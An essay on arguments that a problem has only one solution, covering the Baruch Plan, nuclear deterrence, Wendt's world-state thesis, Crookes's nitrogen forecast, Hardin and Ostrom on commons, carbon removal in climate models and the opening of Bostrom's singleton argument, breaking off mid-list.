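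Bernard Baruch, a financier President Truman had chosen as his delegate, presented a revised plan to the United Nations in June. He added punishments for violators and insisted that no country could use its Security Council veto to escape them. The United States would give up its bombs once the controls were working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that countries ban and destroy atomic weapons first and settle the controls afterward. The UN's Atomic Energy Commission backed the American plan in December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan went no further without Soviet consent, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949.

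Each side asked the other to take the first risk. Under the American plan, the Soviet Union would have had to admit foreign inspectors and abandon its own bomb project while the United States still had bombs. Under the Soviet plan, the United States would have destroyed its bombs without knowing what Soviet laboratories were doing. Einstein blamed both governments. He wrote that the Americans had fed other countries' fears by refusing to renounce the bomb unless those countries accepted American terms, and that Soviet leaders believed their social system could not survive under a supranational authority. He proposed starting a world government without the Soviet Union and keeping a place open for it, although he saw "great peril" in that.

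The Baruch Plan failed even though the American and Soviet governments both knew what atomic bombs could do. Knowing that a common authority was needed gave neither government a reason to trust the other during the months or years it would take to build one.

### What happened instead

The main alternative, already under discussion in 1945, was deterrence, in which each side refrains from attacking because the other could destroy it in return. Einstein (1945) wrote in a letter that November that fear of atomic war could deter countries but could also push them into preventive attacks. By 1947 he wanted the United States to keep a stockpile purely to deter others. The strategist Bernard Brodie argued in 1946 that the chief purpose of armed forces would now be to avert wars. George Orwell, writing in Partisan Review's series *Future of Socialism* (1947), thought the worst outcome would be for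 everyone to be too frightened to use the bomb, because the world might then be divided among a few slave-owning superstates that nobody could overthrow.

The advocates of world government had therefore conceived of deterrence as an alternative, but they judged that it could not last, or did not expect the smaller measures that would supplement it. After the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, Washington and Moscow set up a hotline for direct communication and agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, which some writers now treat as a model for AI agreements, most countries promised not to acquire nuclear weapons in return for access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise from the nuclear powers to pursue disarmament. The superpowers then negotiated limits on their own arsenals.

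These measures fit the five kinds of alternative that people tend to overlook:

| Kind of alternative | Examples | What remained unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Combining partial measures | Deterrence together with everything below | All of it depends on governments continuing to cooperate |
| Delaying or forgoing the technology | The NPT; the test bans of 1963 and 1996 | India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the NPT; the 1996 ban never entered into force |
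| Letting someone else do the job | American protection for Germany and Japan; inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency | Allies must trust the protector, and inspectors need access |
| Keeping the problem tolerable | Deterrence; the hotline; limits on missiles and warheads | Thousands of weapons remained |
| Another change that removes the problem | The end of the Cold War, in part | The rivalry later returned |

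Nuclear weapons spread more slowly than many people had feared. In a 1960 campaign debate, John F. Kennedy warned that ten, fifteen or twenty countries might have a nuclear capability by the end of 1964, but only five had tested a bomb by then. In 1963, as president, he said there might be fifteen or twenty nuclear powers by 1975. By that year six countries had tested a device, and Israel had probably built weapons without announcing it. Today nine countries have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. South Africa built six bombs and later dismantled them.

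Kennedy meant these figures partly as warnings, and in 1963 he added that they applied unless his efforts succeeded, so the treaties may be one reason they proved too high. Another is cost, because according to a commentary in UnHerd, a country needs a whole arsenal and the means to launch it, which isn't worth the trouble for most countries.

The limits on existing arsenals have held up less well. The United States left the treaty on missile defenses in 2002 and the one on intermediate-range missiles in 2019. Russia withdrew its ratification of the 1996 test ban in 2023. New START, the last treaty that capped American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026 with no successor, and China is expanding its arsenal. The world has roughly 12,000 warheads, down from a peak of roughly 70,000 in the mid-1980s, but Einstein's remark about lip service is harder to dismiss now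 than in 1991.

### The defenders' reply

A defender of world government can point out that none of these measures removed the danger. In October 1962, Vasily Arkhipov, an officer on a Soviet submarine near Cuba, reportedly talked his captain out of firing a nuclear torpedo. In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system indicated that American missiles were on their way, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. If peace depended on who was on duty, the world may have avoided nuclear war by luck.

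Eighty years is also a short test. If the chance of nuclear war were 1% every year, the chance of going eighty years without one would be about 45%, so the record since 1945 would be no surprise. At 5% a year, the chance would be under 2%. The peace is therefore strong evidence against predictions of an early war but very weak evidence against a steady 1% annual risk, which would make a war about 87% likely over the next two centuries. The record is also subject to survivorship bias, because nobody would be left to study one that ended in extinction. This matters less for the kind of war Einstein had in mind, which he expected a third of humanity to survive.

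The defenders' reply saves one version of the exclusivity premise, that perhaps only a world government could permanently remove the danger of nuclear war. But it doesn't save the claims campaigners made in the 1940s, that without a world government there would be catastrophe within a few years or decades, and that small steps were useless or harmful.

The argument also does not establish that a world government would be safer than deterrence. Einstein feared that a world government might become a tyranny, although he feared another war more. He also acknowledged a risk of civil war, since he did not want to let members secede. A defender of the argument has to compare the yearly risk under deterrence with the yearly risk under a world government, and also account for the danger of the transition. Russell estimated that his proposal to use the American nuclear monopoly might require one or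 two wars.

### Wendt's argument that a world state is inevitable

Wendt's *Why a World State is Inevitable* (2003) gives the fullest academic argument for the prediction. His concept of a world state, which requires a monopoly on legitimate force, is narrower than that of a singleton, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for any single decision-making agency at the top of the world order. But a world state could still be quite loose. In his January 2003 working paper, Wendt allows for national armies under a common command and says that something like a completed European Union, extended to the whole world, would qualify.

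The working paper also explains why the need for a world state would not be enough to produce one. Nuclear weapons make states as vulnerable as individuals in Thomas Hobbes's state of nature, the lawless condition that people escape by submitting to a ruler. But states can deter each other, so they may prefer a nuclear standoff to giving up their sovereignty. Hobbes's reasoning is also a better argument for obeying an existing government than for creating one, because until a government exists, nobody can be sure that others will submit too. This problem, which Wendt describes in the abstract, is much the same as the one that defeated the Baruch Plan.

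To get past this obstacle, Wendt relies on the philosopher G. W. F. Hegel's idea of the struggle for recognition. People want others to acknowledge them as independent persons with rights under a common law, and groups want the same. A ruler can suppress this desire for a long time, but doing so has drawbacks. Hegel added that domination doesn't satisfy the master either, because acknowledgment has little value from someone the master considers worthless. Wendt concludes that unequal arrangements are unstable in the long run.

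Anarchy, the absence of any authority above states, pushes this struggle in a particular direction. It leaves states free to pursue recognition by force. It also makes each of them afraid of falling behind in weapons, so weapons improve and war becomes more and more costly. As the cost rises, states look for ways to recognize one another without fighting. Wendt describes five stages, and explains why each of the first four is unstable:

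1. In a system of states, countries treat each other as enemies without rights. Either the strong conquer the weak, or equals wear each other out and agree to mutual recognition.
2. In a society of states, they respect each other's sovereignty but still fight limited wars. Citizens don't want to die in these wars and press their leaders to stop.
3. In a world society, states settle disputes peacefully, but none has a duty to help if a rogue state attacks another.
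4. Under collective security, all of them defend each member. Any state can still leave, rearm and stop recognizing the others.
5. In a world state, recognition becomes a right that a common authority enforces.

The order of the stages is more logical than historical, and Wendt allows for skipped stages and setbacks. He claims only that two steps forward will eventually balance any step backward. He argues that if the Axis powers had conquered the world in the 1940s, either their subjects would have revolted and restored the system of separate states, or the conquerors would have recognized their subjects and created a world state.

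On timing, Wendt guesses "within 100 years" in the working paper, which he thought might make the process relevant to policymakers. In the version published that December, he changes the guess to "100–200(?) years". He says in both that his argument does not depend on the guess.

### Testing the mechanism

Wendt deserves credit for proposing a mechanism that would produce a world state, whereas Einstein and Russell mostly argued that one was needed and feared the alternative. The weakest part of his argument is the move from collective security to a world state, which the working paper calls "the most difficult step in the argument". Great powers lose the most by giving up sovereignty, but Wendt expects smaller states and armed groups, such as North Korea and al-Qaeda, to acquire weapons that threaten them, until sharing power under a common law looks like the better option.

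North Korea and al-Qaeda have since provided a partial test of Wendt's argument. North Korea left the NPT in 2003 and has tested six nuclear devices. The great powers responded with sanctions, missile defenses and threats of retaliation. The United States responded to al-Qaeda with war, surveillance and targeted killing. Neither threat made the United States more willing to submit to a world authority. Two decades are a small part of Wendt's two-century timeline, but these cases show that great powers can respond to threats in other ways, and his argument holds only if those responses eventually fail.

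Wendt's evidence from history has a similar weakness. He cites an estimate that there were 600,000 independent political communities in 1000 BC, compared with fewer than 200 states in 2003. But the number of states rose in the twentieth century as empires broke up. Wendt counts this in his favor too, arguing that colonized peoples were struggling for recognition and that only groups that have it can join a larger union freely. He may be right, but if mergers and breakups both support the theory, and it has no deadline, it is hard to say what would count against it. He does suggest two other tests, the histories of existing states and computer simulations, though neither would reveal much about what today's great powers will do.

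Shannon (2005), in *Wendt's Violation of the Constructivist Project*, objects that Wendt's theory leaves too little room for human choice. Wendt helped found constructivism, which holds that international politics depends on how states understand themselves and each other. If that is so, Shannon argues, history can move backward as well as forward, and a world state is possible but not inevitable. Wendt replied in *Agency, Teleology and the World State* (2005) that the system as a whole has a direction and moves in that direction through people's choices. On his account, people choose freely, but the developing structure increasingly determines which choices make sense to them.

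This reply is partly right. An insurer can forecast how many customers will die next year without knowing which ones, so free or unpredictable individual acts don't rule out a predictable total. But the insurer has many thousands of customers whose deaths are mostly independent. There is only one international system, and a few governments dominate it. A single decision in Washington, Moscow or Beijing can change its course, so individual choices may not average out.

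Other critics deny that states must choose between anarchy and a world state. Hugo Grotius in the seventeenth century and Hedley Bull in the twentieth described an international society in which sovereign states accept common rules, diplomacy and mutual obligations without a government above them. Bull also noted that even when states are insecure, their citizens can live safely and prosper as long as war doesn't break out. Immanuel Kant feared that a world monarchy would become a soulless despotism and then collapse into anarchy, and he preferred a league of free republics. Wendt answers that a despotic world state would be unstable, and that states in a league could still withdraw their recognition and go to war. That is a fair criticism of leagues, but a flawed arrangement can last for centuries, and the flaw alone doesn't show that a world state will replace it.

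Events at the United Nations Security Council give further reason to doubt that a desire for recognition brings states together at all. In February 2022 Russia vetoed a draft resolution demanding its withdrawal from Ukraine. Two days later the Council sent the matter to the General Assembly through a procedural vote, which cannot be vetoed. Both camps appealed to the UN Charter and to international law. In a 2016 joint declaration on promoting international law, Russia and China had stressed the equality of sovereign states and opposed interference in their affairs. Governments that appeal to the same principles of law and equal status can thus form rival blocs, each claiming to represent the international community. Wendt could call this a temporary setback, but it suggests that the struggle for recognition can strengthen attachment to sovereignty as easily as weaken it.

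Wendt also compares the international system to a young animal, which will inevitably become an adult unless disease or death interrupts its growth. Nuclear war could interrupt the system's development in the same way. If the chance of a catastrophe from which humanity never recovered were 0.5% each year, humanity would have a slightly less than even chance of avoiding one for the next 150 years, the middle of Wendt's published range.

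## Three resource problems said to have one solution: fertiliser, shared land and carbon removal

Nobody has built the world government that its advocates demanded. In 1898 the British chemist William Crookes called for a way to make fertiliser from air, and within fifteen years chemists had a method working on a large scale, although not the one he expected. The ecologist Garrett Hardin argued in 1968 that shared land needs an owner or a ruler, but villagers had been managing it another way for centuries. Computer models in climate research gave carbon removal as the answer largely because modellers had assumed from the start that the world solves the climate problem.

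### Crookes's wheat shortage

In his *Address of the President before the British Association*, Crookes warned that Britain and other countries were "in deadly peril of not having enough to eat". He counted 516.5 million "bread-eaters", mostly people of European descent, whose number was growing by more than six million a year. They needed 2,324 million bushels of wheat annually, but the latest harvest had produced only 1,921 million, and stocks from earlier years had hidden the gap. Crookes reviewed each wheat-growing country and concluded that farmers could add at most about 100 million acres to the 163 million they already used. At the world's average yield of 12.7 bushels an acre, the new land would feed the growing population until 1931.

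After that, yields would have to rise. Crookes expected demand for wheat to reach 3,260 million bushels in thirty years, and to meet it the existing fields would have to produce 20 bushels an acre. Wheat needs nitrogen, but plants cannot use nitrogen gas from the air until it is "fixed", or combined with other elements in compounds such as ammonia or nitrate. At Rothamsted, an English research farm, a field yielded 11.9 bushels an acre over thirteen years without manure and 36.4 over the next thirteen with sodium nitrate and other minerals. From these results Crookes calculated that the world would need another 12 million tons of nitrate a year. The only large source was a desert in Chile, and he thought its deposits would last no more than four years at that rate.

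He then ruled out the alternatives. Gasworks produced too little ammonia, and the deposits of guano (bird droppings) were nearly gone. Clover has bacteria on its roots that fix nitrogen, but land planted with it too often became "clover sick". Nobody had an effective way to return the nitrogen in sewage to the fields. He also dismissed other grains because he believed that wheat had made what he called the Caucasian race superior, so racial prejudice had narrowed the problem before he looked for solutions.

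That left fixing nitrogen from the air. Crookes said that unless people could class this "among certainties to come", wheat-eaters would lose their place in the world to other races. This comes close to inferring that fixation would happen because it was needed, but he also had independent evidence. In 1892 he had shown that a strong electric current makes air burn and produces nitric acid. From a larger experiment by the physicist Lord Rayleigh, he worked out that a ton of nitrate would take 14,000 kilowatt-hours of electricity. The ton would cost £26 with power from steam engines but £5 with hydroelectric power from Niagara Falls, when Chilean nitrate sold for £7 10s. Anyone who could match the lower cost could undersell the Chilean mines, so Crookes had a plausible mechanism for how fixation would come about.

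But Crookes seriously misjudged its scale. He said that Niagara alone could power the production of all 12 million tons "without much lessening its mighty flow". By his own figures, this would take 168 billion kilowatt-hours a year, or about 19 gigawatts of continuous power. The river's entire flow, over its full drop from Lake Erie to Lake Ontario, could supply less than 6. He expected industry to improve greatly on Rayleigh's laboratory results, but the Norwegian furnaces that later used this method produced only slightly more nitrate per unit of electricity.

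### How chemists came to make ammonia

Inventors in several countries tried to solve the problem. According to Hydro's *1900*, the Norwegian company's account of its own origins, two Americans named Bradley and Lovejoy tried the electric method at Niagara, but their equipment soon broke down and they gave up by 1904. In Norway, Kristian Birkeland and Sam Eyde made it profitable because Norwegian hydroelectric power was exceptionally cheap. The German chemists Adolf Frank and Nikodem Caro developed a different method, combining nitrogen with calcium carbide to make a fertilizer called cyanamide. By 1918, 35 plants were using this method to fix 325,000 tonnes of nitrogen a year, according to Wikipedia's *History of the Haber process*.

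The winning method combined nitrogen and hydrogen directly into ammonia. One molecule of nitrogen and three of hydrogen make two of ammonia, so the gas takes up less room after the reaction, and high pressure pushes the reaction forward. Temperature is harder to get right, because the gases react very slowly when cool but heat breaks the ammonia apart again. Wilhelm Ostwald thought he had made ammonia this way in 1900, until Carl Bosch, a young chemist at the German company BASF, showed that he was wrong. Henry Le Chatelier gave up after an explosion in 1901.

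Fritz Haber began work on the reaction in 1904. At about 1,000°C and ordinary pressure, only about one part in ten thousand of the gas became ammonia, which seemed too little for industry. His rival Walther Nernst calculated that even this figure was too high and said so at a scientific meeting in 1907. Haber and his assistant Robert Le Rossignol repeated the measurements under pressure to defend their work, which drew them back to a problem Haber had largely abandoned. Johnson (2022), in *Making Ammonia*, treats the exchange between Haber and Nernst as central to the discovery. By 1909 Haber had a working apparatus that used a pressure of nearly 200 atmospheres and an osmium catalyst, removed the ammonia as it formed, and recirculated the remaining gas.

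BASF, which had also been experimenting with electric arcs, paid for Haber's later work and assigned Bosch to turn the process into an industry. Osmium was too scarce, so Bosch's colleague Alwin Mittasch ran thousands of tests to find a cheap iron-based catalyst. Hydrogen weakened the steel reactors until they burst, so Bosch had to redesign them. The first factory opened in 1913 and made 40 tons of ammonia a day in its first year, according to Borchers's *Zahlen, bitte! 180 million tons of ammonia thanks to the Haber-Bosch process*. The First World War then gave Germany a second reason to want synthetic ammonia. The British blockade cut off Chilean nitrate, which was used in explosives as well as fertilizer, and the German government helped pay to expand ammonia production rapidly.

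Need led to supply here because farmers and arms makers already paid for nitrate, so anyone who found a cheaper source was sure of customers. Rival teams could try several methods at once, and most failures cost only money, so others could learn from them. The work did not require governments to trust one another, as founding a world government would have. But demand could not guarantee that a cheap catalyst existed. If iron had not worked, the world might have relied for much longer on cyanamide and on nitrate made with Norwegian hydropower.

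### What happened by 1931

Crookes invited his listeners to judge his forecast in thirty years. In September 1931 the soil scientist Sir John Russell told the same association, in a speech titled *The Changing Outlook in Agriculture*, that the world was producing far more food than it could sell and that farmers in all civilised countries were in trouble as a result. He called Crookes's figures "remarkably accurate" and thought the world would have starved if farming had not changed since 1898. By 1931, factories that fixed nitrogen from the air had become the main source of nitrogen fertiliser. But Russell gave much of the credit for the glut to plant breeders and engineers, and to the settlement of new farmland in the British Empire and South America.

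New land seems to have mattered most. *Trends of Yield in Major Wheat Regions Since 1885* (Bennett, 1938) covers fourteen regions that together grew most of the world's wheat outside Russia and China. Their combined yield, averaged over nine-year periods, stayed between 13.4 and 14.9 bushels an acre for half a century, while farmers plowed more land. Crookes had thought that the land would run out and yields would have to rise to 20 bushels. In Australia the wheat area grew from 3 million to 18 million acres between 1885 and 1930. Saskatchewan added nearly 8 million acres between 1905 and 1915, although Crookes had dismissed hopes for the Canadian prairies as exaggerated.

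Fertiliser did help. Bennett found that yields rose in northern Europe, France and Italy, where farmers used more of it and planted better varieties, but the spread of wheat onto dry plains with low yields held down the average. Australian farmers relied mostly on phosphate because their soils needed much less nitrogen.

The exclusivity premise was therefore false for the date Crookes gave. Sir John Lawes and Sir Henry Gilbert, who had run the Rothamsted experiments he relied on, did not share his alarm at the time. But the premise has since become much closer to the truth. The world's population has quadrupled since 1931, and by the usual estimates between two-fifths and half of all people now eat food that depends on synthetic nitrogen. Crookes was right about the kind of solution, but he chose the wrong method and expected the need several decades too early.

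In 1932, the economist Joseph Davis examined Crookes's failed forecast. According to *In Memoriam Joseph Stancliffe Davis* (1975), he checked each part of the argument and the quality of Crookes's information. He concluded that the main obstacles to rising living standards were "political and social factors, not natural or economic limitations".

### Hardin's shared pasture

Garrett Hardin's essay "The Tragedy of the Commons" was mainly about overpopulation, but its most famous passage describes a pasture open to all. Suppose ten herders share it. An extra cow is worth $100 to its owner but does $200 of damage to the grazing, a loss the ten share equally. The owner gains $100 and loses $20, so he is $80 better off, although the group as a whole loses $100. Every herder reasons the same way, and together they ruin the pasture.

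Hardin thought people could prevent this by turning the pasture into private property or by having an authority ration its use. For population he recommended "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon". He predicted that people would ruin the commons if they didn't take this advice, but he didn't predict that they would take it. His argument therefore combined an exclusivity premise with a prescriptive conclusion. An example of people sharing a resource for a long time without an owner or an outside authority would refute the premise.

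The political scientist Elinor Ostrom collected many such cases in *Governing the Commons* (1990) and shared the 2009 Nobel prize in economics for her work. In the Swiss village of Törbel, farmers have shared mountain pastures for centuries. A rule from 1517 forbids anyone to send more cows up in summer than they can feed through the winter, which links each family's share of the pasture to the hay it can grow on its own land. A local official could fine anyone who broke the rule and keep half the fine, so he had a reason to look for violations.

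Fishers at Alanya, on the Turkish coast, had fought over the best places to set their nets. In the 1970s they listed the usable sites and began to assign them by lot each September. Each boat moved one site east every day from September to January, then moved back west from January to May, so everyone got a turn at the best places. The rules took very little effort to enforce, because a fisher who found someone else on his site would complain at once. In Valencia, Spain, farmers elected the officials who shared out irrigation water, and a weekly water court settled their disputes.

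Ostrom also studied failures, including fisheries in Turkey and Sri Lanka where the users could not agree on limits or could not enforce them. By comparing them with the successes, she arrived at eight "design principles" common to the arrangements that lasted:

1. Everyone knows who may use the resource and where its boundaries are.
2. The rules suit local conditions, and people who benefit more also contribute more.
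3. Most of the people who live under the rules can help to change them.
4. The users check on each other, or the people who do the checking answer to the users.
5. Penalties start small and grow with repeated or serious offenses.
6. People can settle disputes quickly and cheaply.
7. Outside governments respect the users' right to make their own rules.
8. When the resource is part of a larger system, small groups work within larger ones.

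Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás (2010) analyzed 91 studies in *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management* and found the principles "well supported empirically". They also proposed splitting three of the principles into two parts each. For example, the first combines a rule about who belongs to the group with a rule about where the resource ends, and a village can have one without the other. The title of an earlier version, *Design Principles are not Blue Prints, but are They Robust?* (2009), cautions against treating the principles as instructions. They describe arrangements that lasted, and a government that follows them won't necessarily create one. Most of the evidence also comes from case studies, which can't easily show whether good monitoring keeps a group together or a close-knit group finds monitoring easy.

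Thirty years after the essay, Hardin (1998), in *Extension of The Tragedy of the Commons*, wrote that his "weightiest mistake" had been to leave out the word "unmanaged". An unmanaged commons was sure to be ruined, but a managed one might succeed or fail. He still described management as "either socialism or the privatism of free enterprise", which leaves out the farmers of Törbel. His own phrase about mutual coercion describes them rather well, since they agreed on rules and fined people who broke them. The correction also makes his claim harder to test, because no surviving pasture can be a counterexample if any arrangement that preserves a pasture counts as management.

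Hardin was right about the danger to resources that anyone may use without limit, such as fish in the open ocean. But the remedies he named can also fail. Canada took control of the waters off Newfoundland in 1977 and limited the catch, but the cod still collapsed, and the government closed the fishery in 1992. Hardin also turned out to be wrong about population, the subject he cared about most. Women had about five children on average when he wrote and have slightly more than two today. China and India used coercion, but birth rates also fell in most countries that didn't, as child deaths declined, girls stayed in school and contraceptives became available.

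Ostrom's cases refute the claim that a commons always needs an owner or an outside authority, but they don't prove that every group can manage without one. The groups in her main cases had about 50 to 15,000 members, who mostly lived near one another and expected to stay. Eight billion people share the atmosphere, and no outside government exists to support the rules they make.

### Carbon removal in climate scenarios

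In the 2015 Paris Agreement, governments promised to keep global warming well below 2°C and to try to limit it to 1.5°C. To study how the world could do this, researchers use integrated assessment models, computer programs that combine simplified versions of the economy, the energy system, land use and the climate. The user sets a temperature limit, and a typical program searches for the cheapest way to stay within it. Many of the solutions relied heavily on removing carbon dioxide from the air, also called negative emissions.

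Simple arithmetic explains much of this. Warming depends mainly on the total amount of carbon dioxide that people add to the air, so a temperature limit works like a budget:

total emissions − total removals ≤ budget.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate science, estimated that the world could emit 400 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from the start of 2020 and still have a two-in-three chance of keeping warming within 1.5°C. The world was emitting about 40 billion tonnes a year. If emissions fell in a straight line to zero over thirty years, they would total 600 billion tonnes, so the world would have to remove at least 200 billion. To avoid any removal, emissions falling in a straight line would have to reach zero in twenty years. If the model's assumptions don't allow emissions to fall that fast, every solution it finds will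 include removal.

The search for the lowest cost also favors removal, because the models discount future costs. At 5% a year, a common choice, spending $200 to remove a tonne in fifty years counts as spending about $17 today. The program therefore puts off any cut that costs more than $17 a tonne now if it can remove the same tonne later. Many scenarios also applied the limit only at the end of the century, so temperatures could exceed it for decades as long as removal brought them back down by then.

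Finally, the program can select only from the options its designers included. Experts told Carbon Brief's *In-depth* that the main form of removal in the scenarios for the IPCC's 2014 report was bioenergy with carbon capture and storage (BECCS). Power plants would burn crops or wood, capture the carbon dioxide these had absorbed while growing, and store it underground. Only a handful of scenarios also included planting new forests.

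In 2014, Sabine Fuss and colleagues found that of the 116 scenarios in the IPCC's database that were likely to keep warming below 2°C, 101 (87%) needed global emissions to fall below zero, mostly through BECCS. Jackson (2017) wrote that all the existing scenarios for the stricter limit relied on a rapid expansion of negative emissions, and that the idea was gaining ground among policymakers.

The 87% figure is a share of scenarios, not the probability that large-scale removal will happen. The scenarios are not independent, because researchers often ran the same model many times with slightly different settings. They also cover only futures in which the world meets the limit, because when a model could not meet it, there was usually no scenario to report. Many models could not meet the strictest limits without carbon capture. At best, the figure indicates how likely removal is if the world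 meets the limit. The modelers said they were not making predictions.

### The dispute over negative emissions

Anderson and Peters (2016), in *The trouble with negative emissions*, argued that this reliance was dangerous because it gave governments an excuse to delay cutting emissions. They called the technologies "an unjust and high-stakes gamble" and denied that they were an insurance policy (quoted in Magill 2016). They did not oppose research into removal, but wanted governments to plan as if it would not work on a large scale. If the world counted on removing 1,000 billion tonnes, as some scenarios did, and then removed none, it would end up about 0.45°C warmer than planned.

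Other scientists replied in a letter, which Geoengineering Monitor (2016) summarized along with Anderson and Peters's response. They compared removal to a life preserver, which is worth throwing to a drowning person even though it may not save them. This is a good argument for developing the technology, but it does little to address Anderson and Peters's main worry, that governments might delay emissions cuts because they expect removal to work later. How much the promise of removal delays cuts is an empirical question, and the answer may differ from one government to another.

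Researchers meanwhile looked for other ways to stay within the limit. *Risks of relying on tomorrow's 'negative emissions' to guide today's mitigation action* (Stockholm Environment Institute, 2016) concluded that pathways with much less removal "could prove viable", and that reforestation and the restoration of ecosystems could supply most of what they needed. In 2018 the IPCC published four example pathways that all bring warming to 1.5°C or less by the end of the century, but with very different amounts of BECCS:

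| What the pathway assumes | Carbon dioxide removed by BECCS by 2100 (billion tonnes) |
|---|---|
| Much lower energy use, through more efficient buildings, transport and devices | 0 |
| Healthier diets, less waste and international cooperation | 151 |
| Society and technology develop much as in the past | 414 |
| High use of energy and resources | 1,191 |

The first pathway relies on reducing energy demand, an option that earlier researchers had mostly left out. They usually assumed that demand would grow with population and income, and then asked how to supply it. Arnulf Grubler and colleagues, who designed the low-energy scenario, asked instead how people could have warm homes and good transport with about 40% less energy. Their scenario still removes some carbon dioxide by restoring forests, so it shows that the limit could be met without BECCS, but not that it could be met without any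 removal. It is uncertain whether energy use will fall that fast, and so far it has continued to rise.

People already remove carbon dioxide from the air, but almost entirely by methods other than those the models emphasized. Smith, Grassi and colleagues (2026), in *Current levels of CDR*, estimate that people remove about 2.2 billion tonnes a year, the vast majority of it by planting trees. That total is about 5% of what the world emits. Newer methods, including BECCS and machines that filter the air, are growing quickly but are still a "tiny fraction" of the total, according to *The State of Carbon Dioxide Removal* (2026).

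Delay has made removal harder to avoid. Scientists now expect warming to pass 1.5°C within about a decade, and Carbon Brief explains that the world could then reach the target only "from above", by removing enough carbon dioxide to lower the temperature. Once emissions have used up the carbon budget, the only alternatives to removal are cutting other warming gases such as methane or trying to reflect sunlight. The exclusivity premise, doubtful in 2014, is therefore now much stronger for the 1.5°C target. But the success premise has become weaker, because to have a chance of meeting the target, the world would have to expand the new removal technologies faster than it expanded solar power, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026).

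### Famous cases and ordinary forecasts

Crookes, Hardin and the climate scenarios are unusually well documented, which makes them a poor sample of only-solution arguments. People still discuss Crookes because chemists solved his problem so dramatically, and Ostrom's Nobel prize helped to make Hardin's mistake famous. Hardly anyone remembers such an argument when the problem quietly went away or nobody solved it. These cases therefore don't show that only-solution arguments succeed a third of the time, or at any other rate.

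To estimate a success rate, a researcher would have to choose a source in advance, such as every presidential address to the British Association, collect every claim in it that a problem had only one solution, and find out what happened. No such count seems to exist. Individual cases can still show what is possible. One village that has shared a pasture for centuries is enough to refute the claim that this can't be done, and the history of ammonia shows that profit and rivalry can lead people to invent what is needed, though not how often this happens.

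Studies of long-range forecasting come closer to giving a rate, although they cover predictions of every kind. In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed a hundred technical innovations they considered very likely by 2000. Richard Albright had experts review the list in 2002, and they judged that fewer than half of the innovations had arrived on time. About 80% of the forecasts about computers and communications were correct, probably because progress in those fields had followed steady trends.

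Philip Tetlock and colleagues reported in 2023 on forecasts experts had made in 1988 and 1997, some for 25 years ahead. Specialists did better than well-informed generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but no better at predicting changes to national borders. So expertise can improve forecasts even decades ahead, but only on some subjects.

Such studies are rare. Luke Muehlhauser of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy reviewed the subject in 2019 and found that most old long-range forecasts were too vague to score and that few gave probabilities. Crookes at least gave a quantity and a date, so Davis could work out where the forecast had gone wrong.

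## A single world authority as the only cure for failures of coordination

The farmers of Törbel could fine a neighbor who grazed too many cows, but countries and AI developers have no one above them who can penalize them in the same way. Nick Bostrom has argued since the early 2000s that some dangers will remain until the world has a singleton, a single authority at the top. He is much less sure that there will be one.

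### What counts as a singleton

Bostrom (2005) writes in *What is a Singleton?* that the agency at the top could prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, and could control the major features of its domain, such as taxes and the division of territory.

A world government is only one example of a singleton. A dictator could be one, and so could an AI too powerful for anyone to thwart. A singleton doesn't have to be an organization. By Bostrom's definition, there would also be one if all advanced cultures shared the same basic values, or if everyone followed a moral code that rewarded its followers and enforced itself. But a government of the whole Earth would not qualify if independent space colonies were within reach.

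All singletons, he writes, share "the ability to solve global coordination problems", in which everyone would be better off if all acted together but each party has a reason not to. This broad definition makes a singleton more likely than a world state, because there are more ways to get one. It also makes the exclusivity premise less informative, because almost any arrangement that reliably solves global coordination problems would count as a singleton. Hardin's word "managed" had the same defect. In the comments on *Singletons Rule OK*, a 2008 blog post by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, one reader noted that a shared moral code would qualify. Another replied that under such a broad definition "we are already in a singleton". The claim that only a singleton will do is worth debating only if "singleton" means an authority that can overrule every government and company.

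### The argument from evolution

In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom (2004) questions whether evolution will keep producing things that people value. He imagines a future with uploads, which are working computer models of particular people's brains. Uploads can copy themselves and hire specialized modules to do parts of their thinking. Those who keep their whole minds are less efficient and lose out, eventually leaving a rich and intelligent society with no conscious members. In a second scenario, the survivors are conscious but do nothing except work, because humor, love, games and art no longer help anyone compete.

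His argument runs as follows:

1. Suppose that competition, left alone, favors agents that lack what people value.
2. There are then two possible remedies: to stop such agents from arising, or to change the conditions so that agents with worthwhile lives do best.
3. The first remedy fails. Some people alive today would already give up leisure to get ahead, and preventing every new variant might require a society that bans experiment.
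4. The second remedy requires taxes, subsidies or bans that favor worthwhile lives.
5. A country that adopted these alone would produce less than its rivals and eventually lose out to them.
6. Only a power without rivals could therefore keep them in place.

The argument depends mostly on its fifth step. Suppose two countries start equally rich, and one gives up half a percentage point of growth to protect the kind of life it values. If it grows at 4.5% a year and the other at 5%, its share of their combined wealth falls from half to about 8% in 500 years. The slower-growing country might still survive, and even be richer than before. Bostrom thinks this would be a disaster anyway, because its rival would use up resources that could have supported better lives.

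The argument leaves out the possibility that an agent that wants a good future could work as hard as its rivals now and put off enjoyment until the competition is over. Competition would then favor patience, which is compatible with almost any values. This works only if agents can keep their values for a very long time and pass them to their successors, and Bostrom gives reasons to doubt that they can. He does consider a war in which some agents with worthwhile lives bargain their way into the winning alliance, but he calls this a "costly and risky detour" and says that the victorious alliance would itself be a kind of singleton.

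Bostrom writes that there is "no strong reason either for or against" the assumption in the first step. Even if a singleton is the only way to avoid catastrophe, he considers what to promote now "a separate question", since a singleton could also make an oppressive regime global and permanent. The 2004 paper therefore argues only conditionally that a singleton is the sole solution, doesn't predict that one will emerge, and hardly recommends creating one.

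### The singleton hypothesis

The prediction comes in the 2005 note. The singleton hypothesis is that intelligent life from Earth "will (eventually) form a singleton". Bostrom calls it "an open question" and gives his own opinion that it is "more likely true than not". He offers four reasons:

- Societies have grown from bands of hunter-gatherers to chiefdoms, city-states, nation states and international bodies, and a singleton would continue the trend.
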